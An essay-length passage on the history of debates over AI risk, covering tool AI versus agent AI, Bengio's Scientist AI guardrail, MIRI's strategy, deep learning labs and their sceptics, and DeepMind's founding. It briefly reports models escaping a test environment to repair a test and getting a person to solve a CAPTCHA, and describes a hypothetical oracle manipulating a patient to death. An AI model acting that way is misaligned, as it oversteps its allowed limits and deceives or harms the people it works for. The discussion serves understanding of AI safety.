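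His emails to Tallinn show the weakness of this approach. He argued that most useful superhuman programs, including chess programs, came from people writing the right algorithm, not from machines teaching themselves given only the rules. He was right about chess in 2011, but in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess from the rules alone. The history of software was decent evidence about the next few years of software but much weaker evidence about machines built by other methods.

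### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) disputed the history, arguing that most software does not make suggestions to anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without asking, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. Software that consults people is easier to notice because it interacts with them. Programmers leave out human approval wherever it is too burdensome or adds too little.

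He also criticized the Google Maps example. Karnofsky's code checked every possible action, but no route planner checks every route. A standard method, A* search, explores the most promising partial routes first, using an estimate of the distance still to go. A faster version, weighted A*, guarantees only a route within a fixed factor of the best one. If the factor is 1.5 and the best route takes 30 minutes, the program might return a route that takes up to 45. Which route it returns depends partly on how the search works. An AGI planning something harder than a drive would have far more room for this kind of variation, so the user would get a plan shaped by both the goal and the options the search reached most easily.

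The second step is also difficult. Deep Blue's reason for recommending a pawn move is a tree of billions of positions. A machine that proposes a protein to cure cancer may be unable to give a reason that anyone could check. The designers could reward it for explanations that people understand and believe, but then it would be choosing its words for their effect on the listener. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a commenter in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine replies that the disease is incurable and death is certain. The patient despairs and commits suicide. The prediction was accurate, and it got rid of the disease at no cost.

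Yudkowsky concluded that building a safe tool would take much the same skills as building a safe agent. In the comments, Karnofsky offered a concrete test based on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent. A program would calculate AIXI's best plan, print it in readable form and answer questions about it, but would contain no instructions for carrying it out. People would adjust the goal until the plan looked safe, and then act on it by other means.

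Yudkowsky answered that AIXI could not represent such a goal. AIXI predicts what it will sense next by combining an enormous number of programs, and nobody knows what the parts of those programs refer to. Its goals can therefore concern only its own sense data. A user who wanted a healthy patient could ask only for a plan that made a camera show one. Nobody had solved this problem even for a toy universe such as the Game of Life, where simple patterns move across a grid of cells.

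This objection was good against AIXI but weaker against tools in general, because nobody was going to build AIXI. Yudkowsky's more modest claim stood up well. He argued that tool AI was not such an obvious answer that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, and he could point out that none of Minsky, Good or Hassabis had proposed it.

### The pressure to remove the person

Tallinn had raised another problem in 2011, that competition would press owners not to leave their machines idle while a person read the output. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, developed this into the best-known case against tool AI in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The essay relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time.

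If a machine takes 50 minutes to do a job and a person takes 10 minutes to check it, dropping the check makes the job 1.2 times faster, which may not be worth the risk. If the machine then becomes 100 times faster, its part takes 30 seconds and the whole job takes ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it checking. Dropping the check now makes the job 21 times faster. The person may also add little. In "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams, human players at first improved on their programs, but from about 2007 they increasingly lost games through their own mistakes.

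Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should at least match the best tool, and it will do better wherever acting helps. Acting includes choosing which data to learn from, which part of a problem to spend time on, and when to run an experiment. Even Google Maps changes the traffic it is predicting, because thousands of drivers follow its advice. *Tools want to become agents*, a 2014 post on Less Wrong, adds that a very capable tool is itself an especially useful resource for its owner, so a machine that looks for the best plan is likely to recommend giving the machine more to do.

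The argument about intelligence assumes that the agent can learn when not to act. It concerns ability, not safety, so someone could accept it and still prefer a slower, weaker tool. The economic argument explains why that person's competitors might choose an agent instead.

### Models sold as agents

The leading models of late 2026 are sold as agents that write and run code, operate computers and work for hours on their own. Yet Karnofsky was right that the two steps can be separated. A language model only produces text. Another program reads the text, runs any commands in it, passes the results back to the model and repeats. This second program is Tallinn's master program, and companies compete to make good ones. Users can often tell a coding agent to ask permission before each command, which turns it back into something like a tool, but then they have to wait for its questions.

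*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says that laboratories make AIs agentic because their customers want it. It also argues that engineers could not keep the models docile even if they tried, since training on harder problems makes AIs more driven. It cites OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and another OpenAI model that devised a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA for it. These examples were chosen to support the argument, but a tool as Karnofsky defined it would not have done either.

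Gwern's claim about intelligence looks only partly right. Today's models acquire most of their breadth by predicting a fixed body of text, and they make no choices while doing so. They are trained afterwards on tasks, where they act and are rewarded for success. But training on prediction did not produce pure tools. Gwern later noted that GPT-3, a model trained only to predict text, could imitate agents well. Human writing is full of people pursuing goals, so a model that predicts it well learns how they pursue them.

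Karnofsky and Tallinn also disagreed about how developers would use an early AGI. Karnofsky expected them to ask it for improvements and consider the answers carefully. Tallinn expected them to use it as a programmer, because software teams are always short of good ones. METR's study of Anthropic supports both views, since people stayed in charge while AI considerably sped up the work.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

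The idea of a non-agent returned in 2025. Karnofsky had thought developers would build tools by default, but Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, thought they were building agents by default and that somebody would have to build the alternative on purpose. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and colleagues, describes this alternative as a "Scientist AI". One part would propose theories to explain the data, and another would answer questions by weighing the theories, giving probabilities instead of confident verdicts. It would have no lasting goals of its own. Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to work on it, and Tallinn was among the first donors.

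Scientist AI could speed up research and act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. Before an agent acted, the guardrail would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and block the action if that probability was too high. This partly answers Gwern's economic argument, because customers could keep their agents, and the guardrail would check actions faster than a person could.

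The older objections still apply in part. Anyone with access to a Scientist AI could turn it into an agent by writing a short program that repeatedly asks it which action is most likely to achieve some aim. Bengio and colleagues recognised this and wanted controls on who could use it and how. The guardrail also needs a definition of harm, which brings back the difficulty of stating what people value, and it must predict consequences at least as well as the agent it is checking. A laboratory that builds something this good at prediction will be tempted to sell the agent version. Bengio's proposal depends on governments or companies resisting that temptation, which Karnofsky had expected to be weak.

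### How the institute changed

The institute made changes that addressed many of Karnofsky's organisational complaints, possibly in response to them. It sold its Summit to Singularity University in December 2012, and the next month MIRI (2013) announced its new name, chosen to avoid confusion between the two organisations. It also moved its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. In April, MIRI (2013) set out a strategy of doing less publicity and more mathematics.

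The strategy separated philosophical problems, such as working out what people would want on reflection, from problems precise enough to give to a mathematician, who could work on them without believing anything about superintelligence. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medal winner, commented on one draft result within hours of the institute posting it. Small workshops cost about $5,000 each, so the institute could try several formats before hiring anyone. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the institute published roughly as much technical research that year as in all its earlier years together. Nate Soares, who took over from Muehlhauser in 2015, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, as So8res, that the old institute had made "some obvious mistakes", and pointed readers to Karnofsky's critique.

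The argument about tools continued on 27 October 2013, when Karnofsky met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in computer science there, also attended. In Open Philanthropy's transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky says he called the meeting because he, Amodei and Steinhardt kept telling one another how bad the institute's strategy was.

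Steinhardt thought statistical testing could make an AI reliable. Yudkowsky answered that a thousand draws from a barrel are a good guide to the next draw from the same barrel, but that a superintelligence would act in conditions its tests had not covered. Amodei asked whether Yudkowsky would put a Google vision system, trained by statistical methods that nobody could inspect, inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically willing to, provided the system only supplied information and had no control over how the AI modified itself. That condition was closer to the tool-agent distinction than his 2012 reply suggests.

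MIRI (2014) published a list of the disagreements, and time has settled some of them:

- Amodei and Steinhardt thought a question-answering system was relatively plausible, and Yudkowsky thought it was really hard. Chatbots now answer questions on almost any subject, so they were right, at least below the level of superintelligence.
- Amodei and Steinhardt thought it would not be too hard to examine the internal state of such a system. Yudkowsky expected the insides to be opaque at first and partly transparent later, which describes today's neural networks well.
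- Steinhardt thought that AI below the human level would have little effect on the development of later AI. METR's findings count against him.

Karnofsky argued at the meeting that people should leave the hardest safety problems until better tools could help solve them. Yudkowsky feared that there would be no time left by then. The disagreement is unresolved, although the laboratories have in effect adopted Karnofsky's plan.

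### Karnofsky changes his mind

GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (August 2015) found it plausible that people could lose control of an advanced agent, and judged most of the published counterarguments unconvincing. It still treated Karnofsky's earlier point, that useful non-agents might come first and change the situation, as a source of uncertainty. It estimated that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each spent only about $1 million a year, although Elon Musk had just given $10 million to the field.

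In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that in 2012 he had assumed AI experts had a good reason for ignoring the institute, and had guessed that the reason was the tool-agent distinction. In Open Philanthropy's longer version, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalled moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting people who worked in the field. Most had no counterargument and were either uninterested or worried about seeming unserious. He expected them to ignore or harshly criticize Bostrom's *Superintelligence* when it came out in 2014, but it was well received, and he saw no AI researcher use his argument about tools against it.

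He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. He thought this might make an effective agent much easier to build than an effective tool, and that deep learning made it very hard to see how a program reached its answers. He still considered tools possible, but less likely to prove feasible. These were better reasons than the experts' silence, which he had misread before. He concluded that no field had real expertise in the risk, and that nobody had thought about it more carefully than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

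His change of mind mattered because he now had a large budget. GiveWell Labs had become the Open Philanthropy Project (now Coefficient Giving), which chose grants for the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky announced that AI risk would be a major priority for 2016 and a larger "bet" that year than any of the organization's other causes. In August, Open Philanthropy gave about $5.6 million to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley under Stuart Russell, who had co-written the standard AI textbook. It gave MIRI $500,000 the same month, a modest sum that reflected continuing doubts about MIRI's research.

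MIRI's funding from Open Philanthropy grew, and EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* puts the total at over $14.7 million by July 2022, about 27 times MIRI's entire budget in the year of the theft. But the largest early grant, $30 million over three years, went to OpenAI in 2017 and gave Karnofsky a seat on its board. Amodei, who had been advising Open Philanthropy, was already working there, and much of OpenAI's research at the time consisted of training agents by reinforcement learning.

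## Applied machine learning laboratories

Karnofsky met few AI experts who had an answer to the Singularity Institute, but several applied researchers publicly gave their reasons for disagreeing with it. From 2012 they also had impressive results, and nobody trying to build an AGI had comparable ones.

### Two networks

In 2011 Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, helped set up Google Brain inside Google's secretive Google X laboratory. The project tested deep learning, in which data passes through many layers of simulated neurons and training adjusts the strength of the connections between them. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011), by Le, Ranzato and colleagues, describes the project's best-known experiment, which tested whether a network could learn to recognize faces without labels showing which pictures contained them.

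"Building High-Level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" (2012) describes a network trained on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos. The network had three similar stages, each of which turned its input into a set of features and then rebuilt the input from them. Training minimised the reconstruction error plus 0.1 times a penalty for feature activity, which pushed each stage to capture much of its input with a few active features.

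The team then looked for a neuron that responded to faces, using 37,000 test images of which 13,026 showed one. The best neuron was right 81.7% of the time. Always answering "no face" would have scored 64.8%, and the best of 100,000 random filters scored 74%. When the researchers removed every frame in which other software found a face and trained the network again, its best neuron scored only 72.5%. Other neurons responded to human bodies and to cats, and the experiment became famous for the cats.

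The researchers used labelled images to find the face neuron, but the random filters had the same advantage, so the labels do not explain the gain of about eight points. They also used labels to train the network further to sort ImageNet photographs into 22,000 categories. It classified 15.8% correctly, a 70% relative improvement on the previous best.

ImageNet is a collection of more than 15 million photographs that online workers sorted by hand. A University of Toronto team won its annual competition, which had 1,000 categories, in 2012. Entrants could make five guesses per photograph, and the right label was missing from the Toronto entry's guesses 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) describes the team's network, which looks for the same small patterns everywhere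 in a picture and so needs far fewer connections than one that learns each position separately. The team also simplified the neurons, which made a small test network learn six times faster, and shifted and mirrored the training pictures to get 2,048 versions of each.

| | Google | Toronto |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 10 million video frames, no labels | 1.2 million labelled photographs |
| Adjustable connections | 1 billion | 60 million |
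| Hardware | 1,000 machines | 2 graphics cards |
| Training time | 3 days | 5 to 6 days |

In 2013 Adam Coates and a Stanford team roughly matched the network from Google's experiment with $20,000 of graphics chips. That was a fiftieth of what Google's network cost, according to MIT Technology Review's *A Chinese Internet Giant Starts to Dream* (2014). The Toronto team reported that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster chips and bigger datasets.

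### Where the money went

A competition with a single test makes it easy to see who is ahead. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that the leading computer vision conference had rejected a paper by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, on the grounds that a network gave no insight into how to design a vision system. Their network's error rate, eleven percentage points lower than the runner-up's, was a good answer to that objection. The Knoxville group had deliberately avoided a contest, which left investors and students with no way to compare Goertzel's design with Wang's.

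Deep learning also paid for itself quickly. Baidu, China's dominant search company, began using it for voice search in November 2012, four months after Kai Yu opened its deep learning laboratory in Beijing. Speech recognition errors fell by a quarter and errors in reading printed text by almost a third. Another network learned which adverts people click on, and Baidu's chief executive told investors in April 2014 that the network had helped raise profits. At Google, speech recognition on Android phones became almost as good as human transcription, according to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), and the Brain team went on to rebuild Google Translate.

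In 2014 Baidu hired Ng and planned to spend $300 million over five years on his new laboratory and a development office in California. Goertzel had wanted $25 million, also over five years, for his AGI toddler. A partly built AGI toddler would have been of little use, but a speech recogniser that makes a quarter fewer mistakes is useful as soon as a company installs it. An applied laboratory could therefore justify each step by the results of the last one.

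The AGI builders' main complaint about narrow AI was that people had to rebuild it for every new task. Similarly, a commenter on *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race*, a Less Wrong post, thought that most of the effort in a machine learning project went into specialised data preparation that was no use for a different kind of problem. This was a fair description of the older methods, but the Toronto network took in nearly raw pixel values and learned the rest. Coates, who had worked on helicopters, household robots and image recognition, told MIT Technology Review that machine learning could solve any problem. Each trained network was still narrow, but the same method worked for many tasks.

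Some applied researchers had wanted a general method all along. Ng was attracted to the idea that most of the brain's cortex uses a single learning algorithm to process sight, sound and touch, so that anyone who found it could teach a machine all three. He and Coates wanted their Baidu laboratory to create software that learns by itself, because children learn to recognise cats without 50,000 labelled pictures. Goertzel could have agreed with these views. Ng and Coates differed from him mainly in what they were willing to promise and in having products to improve while they searched for such a method.

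### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the best-known argument against an early superintelligence, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in MIT Technology Review. They were responding to Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass people by about 2045 because computing and related technologies improve exponentially.

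AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) outlines Allen and Greaves' argument that human-level AI needs the right software as well as faster hardware. People could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a "complexity brake" would slow efforts to understand the brain. The deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so progress slows when Kurzweil's forecast requires it to speed up. Copying a brain does not avoid this problem, because even a perfect scan would not show how the parts behave. They also thought AI research was too far behind, and improving too slowly, to build an equivalent from scratch by 2045.

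Kurzweil replied a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen did not appear to have read his book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the substance of his answer. Allen had objected that laws of exponential progress "work until they don't". Kurzweil agreed that particular technologies reach their limits, as vacuum tubes did, but said that researchers then put more effort into finding the next one.

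He also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit in the genome. According to Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, he had estimated the compressed genome at about 50 million bytes. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, or two million for every byte, so most of the wiring must be repetitive.

This calculation shows that the instructions are short, but short instructions can be very hard to understand. *Singularity Schtick* had already made this point against Kurzweil. Ten years after scientists announced the first draft of the human genome, medicine had seen little of the promised benefit.

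Kurzweil's better argument was that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain does the same tasks. Allen and Greaves had written that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". A year later the Toronto network beat systems that experts had designed by hand, and its builders expected more computing power to improve it further. Allen and Greaves had said that running existing software faster would not be enough, but training bigger neural networks on more data turned out to improve them greatly. Cannon (2011), in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, had objected within days that people can build what they don't understand, although he was thinking of brain scans.

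Kurzweil's date is still 19 years away, so neither side has won the bet. A complexity brake could still slow AI research itself, which would be Yudkowsky's "fizzle", but METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest the opposite so far.

### LeCun and the start-up

Vicarious, a start-up in San Francisco, wanted to build general intelligence based on the principles of the brain. It raised $15 million, partly from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* expressed alarm at this and calculated that thirty such projects would amount to about 1,500 person-years of AGI research with no strong incentive to make it safe. A commenter guessed that about 150,000 person-years had already gone into AI in general.

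In October 2013 Vicarious announced that its software could read up to 90% of CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. In the mailing-list thread *Vicarious AI breaks CAPTCHA ‘Turing test’* (2013), LeCun called the announcement "a textbook example of AI hype of the worst kind". He objected that a company testing itself on its own data runs no risk of being beaten. He said that recognising objects in photographs was much harder, and that Google and Baidu already had systems that did it. He advised journalists to ignore start-ups without top results on accepted benchmarks, and to be even more suspicious of any that claimed their software worked like the brain.

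Dileep George of Vicarious answered the charge that the company had invented its own test by saying that the test set was 10,000 CAPTCHAs downloaded from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service, and he published them. He also asked whether LeCun had reacted the same way to Watson. His answer about the test set was a good one, but publishing the images only let other people attempt the task. They still could not check Vicarious's score, and there was no rival result to compare it with.

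LeCun's standard was reasonable, but it was hard on outsiders. The mailing list was for users of brain-inspired software from another company, Numenta. One of them, Ian Danforth, wrote that it now took "extraordinary results to make even modest claims". He worried that researchers would overlook the software's real strengths, such as continuous learning, until it did well on the classic problems.

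LeCun feared hype because he thought it had "killed" AI four times in five decades, twice for neural networks alone. Each time, people made wild claims to impress investors and could not deliver. Open Philanthropy (2016) checked the original sources of many old predictions to see whether past hype was a reason to distrust current forecasts, and placed the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973. Past broken promises are a good reason to check a start-up's numbers, but they are a poor guide to when AGI will come. Forecasters have recently underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it.

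### Overpopulation on Mars

Some applied researchers relied on their own experience to judge the long-term risks of AI. In January 2013 the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price argued in the New York Times that the human brain proves intelligence is physically possible, and so possible artificially, at least in principle. He wrote that the task might be beyond us, but asked readers whether they would bet their grandchildren on it. Dechter (2013), in *Is AI scary?*, answered that he was "not remotely worried", and that many months of toiling over an AI algorithm had informed his view. Such experience is good evidence about the methods of the time, but much weaker evidence about the following decades, which Price was asking about.

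Ng gave the most quoted reason for not working on the problem in a 2015 interview, which Splinter published as *The case against killer robots*. He compared preventing evil AI to fighting overpopulation on Mars. He said people might one day have to deal with evil AI, perhaps in hundreds or thousands of years, but he did not know how to work on it productively now.

Ng pointed out that translation programs had been trained on far more parallel English and Chinese text than any person could read in a lifetime, yet still translated much worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people learn in a very different way, and that human-level AI would need significantly different ideas. He told Fortune (2015) that the successes of the time came from supervised learning, which maps an input such as a picture to an output such as a label. He called this a very narrow form of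 learning and said that nobody had worked out the other forms.

Ng was right that machines learn less efficiently than people, and they still do. But he took this as a sign that human-level AI was far off, and the inefficiency turned out to matter less than he expected. Developers introduced some new designs and trained much larger networks on much more text, and the networks became good translators anyway.

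The comparison with Mars is also flawed because nobody was about to move there in 2015, while several laboratories, one of them inside Google, were already trying to build AGI. Stuart Russell later suggested a closer comparison: planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

Ng usually described the danger as software turning evil or becoming sentient. Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute, made a similar argument. University of Washington CSE's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him saying that people confuse intelligence with autonomy, and that AI would no more pursue its own purposes than a calculator would start making its own calculations. His argument is close to Karnofsky's case for tool AI and has the same weakness. Etzioni also pointed out, correctly at the time, that no program could pass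 a fourth-grade science test.

The sceptics disagreed among themselves. A commenter on V_V's post *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (2016) noted that Ng thought it useless to predict more than five years ahead, while LeCun and Bengio thought advanced AI was far off but approved of people studying its long-term effects. In 2017 LeCun told Castellanos of the Wall Street Journal that machines were decades away from matching human intelligence, a much shorter estimate than Ng's hundreds of years. A few senior researchers were alarmed. According to Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, David McAllester, whose work influenced Deep Blue's algorithms, thought it inevitable that machines would design better versions of themselves and called the prospect "incredibly dangerous".

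### The Stanford panel and its critics

In September 2016, the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-running project at Stanford, set out the applied view in its first report. A panel of 17, including Etzioni and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016), which considers how AI might change a typical North American city in areas such as transport, health care and education. The panel found no reason to think that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and thought it unlikely that anyone would soon build machines with lasting goals of their own.

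*One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100)* predicted that specialised applications would become more common and more useful, including self-driving trucks and delivery robots that could climb the stairs to a front door. The panel had economists and a law professor but nobody from MIRI or the Future of Humanity Institute. Its reassurance about AGI was fairly safe because it looked only 14 years ahead, and even the respondents to Müller and Bostrom's survey mostly expected AGI later than 2030. With four years left until 2030, the forecast looks right about the spread of AI and wrong about its form. The most widely used systems are general models that write, program, translate and answer questions, while robots still struggle with front-door delivery.

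In the same month, Etzioni published his own survey in MIT Technology Review. He had asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence, and 80 replied. None chose the next ten years, 7.5% chose ten to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never. Etzioni (2016) concluded that the data did not support predictions of superintelligence "on the foreseeable horizon".

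Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in November. According to FHI, they criticised the survey's design and the interpretation of its results, and found the results similar to those of Müller and Bostrom's survey. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2045 and superintelligence a few years later would have ticked "more than 25 years", an answer Etzioni counted as a reason not to worry.

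Dafoe and Russell (2016), in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, also say that the risk comes from deploying an optimisation process more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, when the results may be unpredictable and irreversible. This directly answers Ng and Etzioni, because a machine can pursue a badly chosen objective without becoming conscious or malevolent. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had described the problem in 1960, and nobody had solved it. Etzioni apologised for parts of his article, and the editors printed his response beneath the reply.

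### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the fullest statement of the applied position. They call AI "normal" because they expect it to change society over decades, think people can stay in control of it, and think nobody should plan for it as if it were a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

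Allen and Greaves had expected slow invention to hold AI back, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor point to slow adoption. Laboratories can improve their models quickly, but companies then have to turn those models into products, and people have to reorganise their work around them. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electricity because owners first had to redesign buildings laid out around a central steam engine.

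Adoption of machine learning is slowest where mistakes are dangerous, and a good test score can mislead. For example, the health-records company Epic sold hospitals a program to detect sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in real use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting what doctors already knew.

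Narayanan and Kapoor also consider "superintelligence" a misleading idea, because people have always become more powerful by using tools. They expect people with AI to keep up with AI alone at most tasks that matter. They would rely on ordinary safeguards such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and would make society resilient rather than try to restrict who has the technology.

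The AI Futures Project, whose 2025 scenario *AI 2027* imagines a very fast takeoff, gave the main reply. Its members argued that people are adopting AI much faster than institutions approve it, and that many doctors already consult chatbots. Their more important objection was that slow adoption would do little to hold back AI research, because a laboratory that uses its own models to build better ones does not have to wait for hospitals, regulators or factory owners. METR's findings at Anthropic support this objection. However, GPT-6 Astra does far better on mathematics problems than on AutomationBench, which is the kind of gap Narayanan and Kapoor would expect between exam questions and office work.

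Later in 2025, members of the two groups wrote a joint article in which they agreed that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI arriving in the near future would not be normal. Much of their dispute is therefore about timing, as it was between Allen and Kurzweil.

LeCun left Meta in November 2025 to found AMI Labs, according to Longterm Wiki. He holds that language models alone will not reach human-level intelligence, because text contains too little about how the physical world behaves, and he wants machines that learn to predict the results of actions. The clumsiness of today's robots gives his view some support. The advice he gave journalists about Vicarious also applies to his own start-up, because it has a very ambitious aim and an unusual approach.

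Ng still thinks talk of AGI is mostly hype. At the start of 2026 he proposed a "Turing-AGI test", in which a judge spends several days training and supervising a candidate that does a job by computer, such as call-centre work. The candidate may be a machine or a skilled professional, and the machine passes if it does the job as well as the professional. Ng hoped that people would calm down if every system failed. The test resembles Nilsson's employment test but leaves out manual work.

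## DeepMind

DeepMind was the first company with AGI as its stated aim to get results that applied researchers took seriously. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Shane Legg, shared the Singularity Institute's view that AGI might wipe out humanity, but he agreed with the AGI builders about what to do next. He had worked out how he hoped to reconcile these positions before DeepMind was founded.

### Legg's plan for safe AGI

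The Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence gave Legg a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis, but he had a low opinion of the American institute's strategy. In an August 2009 blog post, he described the strategy as a single, centrally coordinated search for a provably correct design. He called this "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that", and thought it almost certain to fail.

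He preferred something like a venture capital firm for AGI. A parent organisation would fund several promising teams, drop the ones that made no progress, and replace them with teams that had new ideas. It would also develop general ideas about safety in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the priority would become making that team's design as safe as possible.

Safety researchers would then at least know what kind of machine they were dealing with. But the plan works only if the parent notices serious progress in time and the leading team is one of its own, since a rival outside the fund could continue its work.

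Legg gave a much gloomier account in a talk at Birkbeck College in London that Halloween. His last slide set out a "Halloween Scenario" for the early 2020s, which Wood (2009) summarised in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg assumed that desktop computers would by then run at a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second. He also assumed that researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks, an early type of many-layered neural network, and would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward.

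From these assumptions Legg concluded that many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, and that some would do well enough to get time on the largest supercomputers, which would run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than the desktops. He thought a program that was nearly human-level on a desktop might suddenly become superintelligent when its builders moved it to a supercomputer, and that nobody could predict what it would do. He expected that no practical theory of Friendly AI would exist by then.

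Parts of Legg's prediction were very accurate. In 2022 Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, officially became the first to pass an exaflop, and there is still no practical theory of Friendly AI. He was wrong about the route, because the systems that took off in the early 2020s were language models trained on text, and their developers did not copy the brain's reward system. Those models were also already running on enormous computers, so nobody made a sudden thousandfold jump in computing power.

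Wood considered two responses. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, but they worked independently in many countries and nobody could direct them. The other was to look for reasons to think AGI would come later, which he considered reckless given the progress Legg had described. One of his readers suggested that people could probably work out Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, and so "possibly too late".

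Legg took much the same view of the order of events in 2011, when Alexander Kruel asked whether researchers should make AI provably friendly before solving AGI. He called it a chicken and egg problem. He thought researchers could usefully study some theoretical questions, but an abstract analysis of safety was "going to be very shaky" because people did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work. A commenter objected that researchers could define a range of designs, verify that all of them were safe, and explore only those. That would be an excellent approach if anyone knew of a range that contained an AGI, but nobody did in 2011.

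In Legg's view, making AGI safe requires largely the same knowledge as building it. This is awkward because anyone who accepts it has a reason to build as fast as the risk-takers, and an outsider can't easily tell a careful builder from an ambitious one.

Legg ranked AI as the century's greatest risk and told Kruel that far more money should go into reducing it, but he thought the main obstacle was cultural and that too much money might even make things worse. He considered awareness of the risk too low but was wary of raising it late. If the mainstream began to worry only when AGI was close, companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. He also expected the people who understood a human-level system to scale it up well past the human level before it began to improve itself. That would give his plan the period it needed between a working AGI and one that no longer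 depended on its designers.

### The chess player and the investor

Legg met Demis Hassabis in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. Hassabis had been one of the best chess players in the world for his age and had written much of the hit computer game *Theme Park* as a teenager. He later ran a games company, Elixir Studios, which closed after he demanded more from its software than his engineers could deliver. He then took a doctorate in neuroscience, studying memory and imagination. In 2010 he and Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a progressive activist and childhood friend of Hassabis. According to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, they meant to solve intelligence by developing AGI and then use it to solve humanity's other problems.

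Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is the fullest account of the company. It draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. Mallaby also spoke to critics and rivals, but the book is probably strongest on Hassabis's own view of events.

Mallaby told the story of the first investment in DeepMind at a public event, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Hassabis went to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco in 2010, where Legg gave a talk on measuring machine intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Towards the future* still recommends that talk to listeners of its podcast. Hassabis wanted to meet Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, one of the Singularity Institute's main donors and a strong chess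 player. Without mentioning his company, Hassabis told Thiel that chess is all about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched the company there.

Thiel invested $2 million for half of the company. Mallaby calls this a derisively small amount, but Hassabis had nobody else to ask. Goertzel, who never found an investor like Thiel, had wanted more than ten times as much for his AGI toddler. He had expected sceptical experts to put rich people off, but Thiel liked bets that most experts would reject, and he had already heard the case for AGI from the people who feared it. Jaan Tallinn, another Singularity Institute donor, also invested.

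DeepMind had no product, and when Thiel's partners eventually asked about this, Hassabis replied that he was working on the biggest invention in the history of humanity. By late 2012 Thiel had stopped putting in money. According to Mallaby's book, Thiel thought AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. AGI was not mainstream, but deep learning was becoming fashionable after the Toronto network's success that year.

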